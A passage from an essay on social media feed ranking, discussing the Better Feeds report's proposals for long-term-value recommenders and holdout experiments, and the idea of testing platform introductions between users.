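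Ovadya quotes supporters of outside ranking services who concede that people might use the extra choice to hear more from their own side. He would rather have users decide together what a platform's ranking should reward.

### The Better Feeds proposals

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's report *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that a list sorted by time is not the only alternative to engagement ranking. It proposes that platforms offer recommender systems designed for long-term user value, meaning results that match what people want on reflection. Iyer, quoted by Tech and Social Cohesion, describes a similar aim as giving people "what they want to want". The institute would make such a system the default for minors and have platforms disclose the data and weights their rankings use.

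It also recommends that platforms run experiments lasting a year or more, withhold the latest ranking changes from a random group of users, and publish how the groups compare. This addresses part of the commercial problem, because a product team judged on how much time people spend on the platform next month will reject almost any feature that sends them into a forty-minute call without advertisements. A team judged on how users fare after a year could at least make a case for such a feature.

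None of the proposals requires a platform to introduce people to each other, and reflection doesn't always favour the outgroup, as the re-sorted tweets showed. But the same kind of experiment could test introductions. A platform could offer them to a random half of its users in a few towns and check a year later whether those users still opened the app and still talked to anyone they had met through it.
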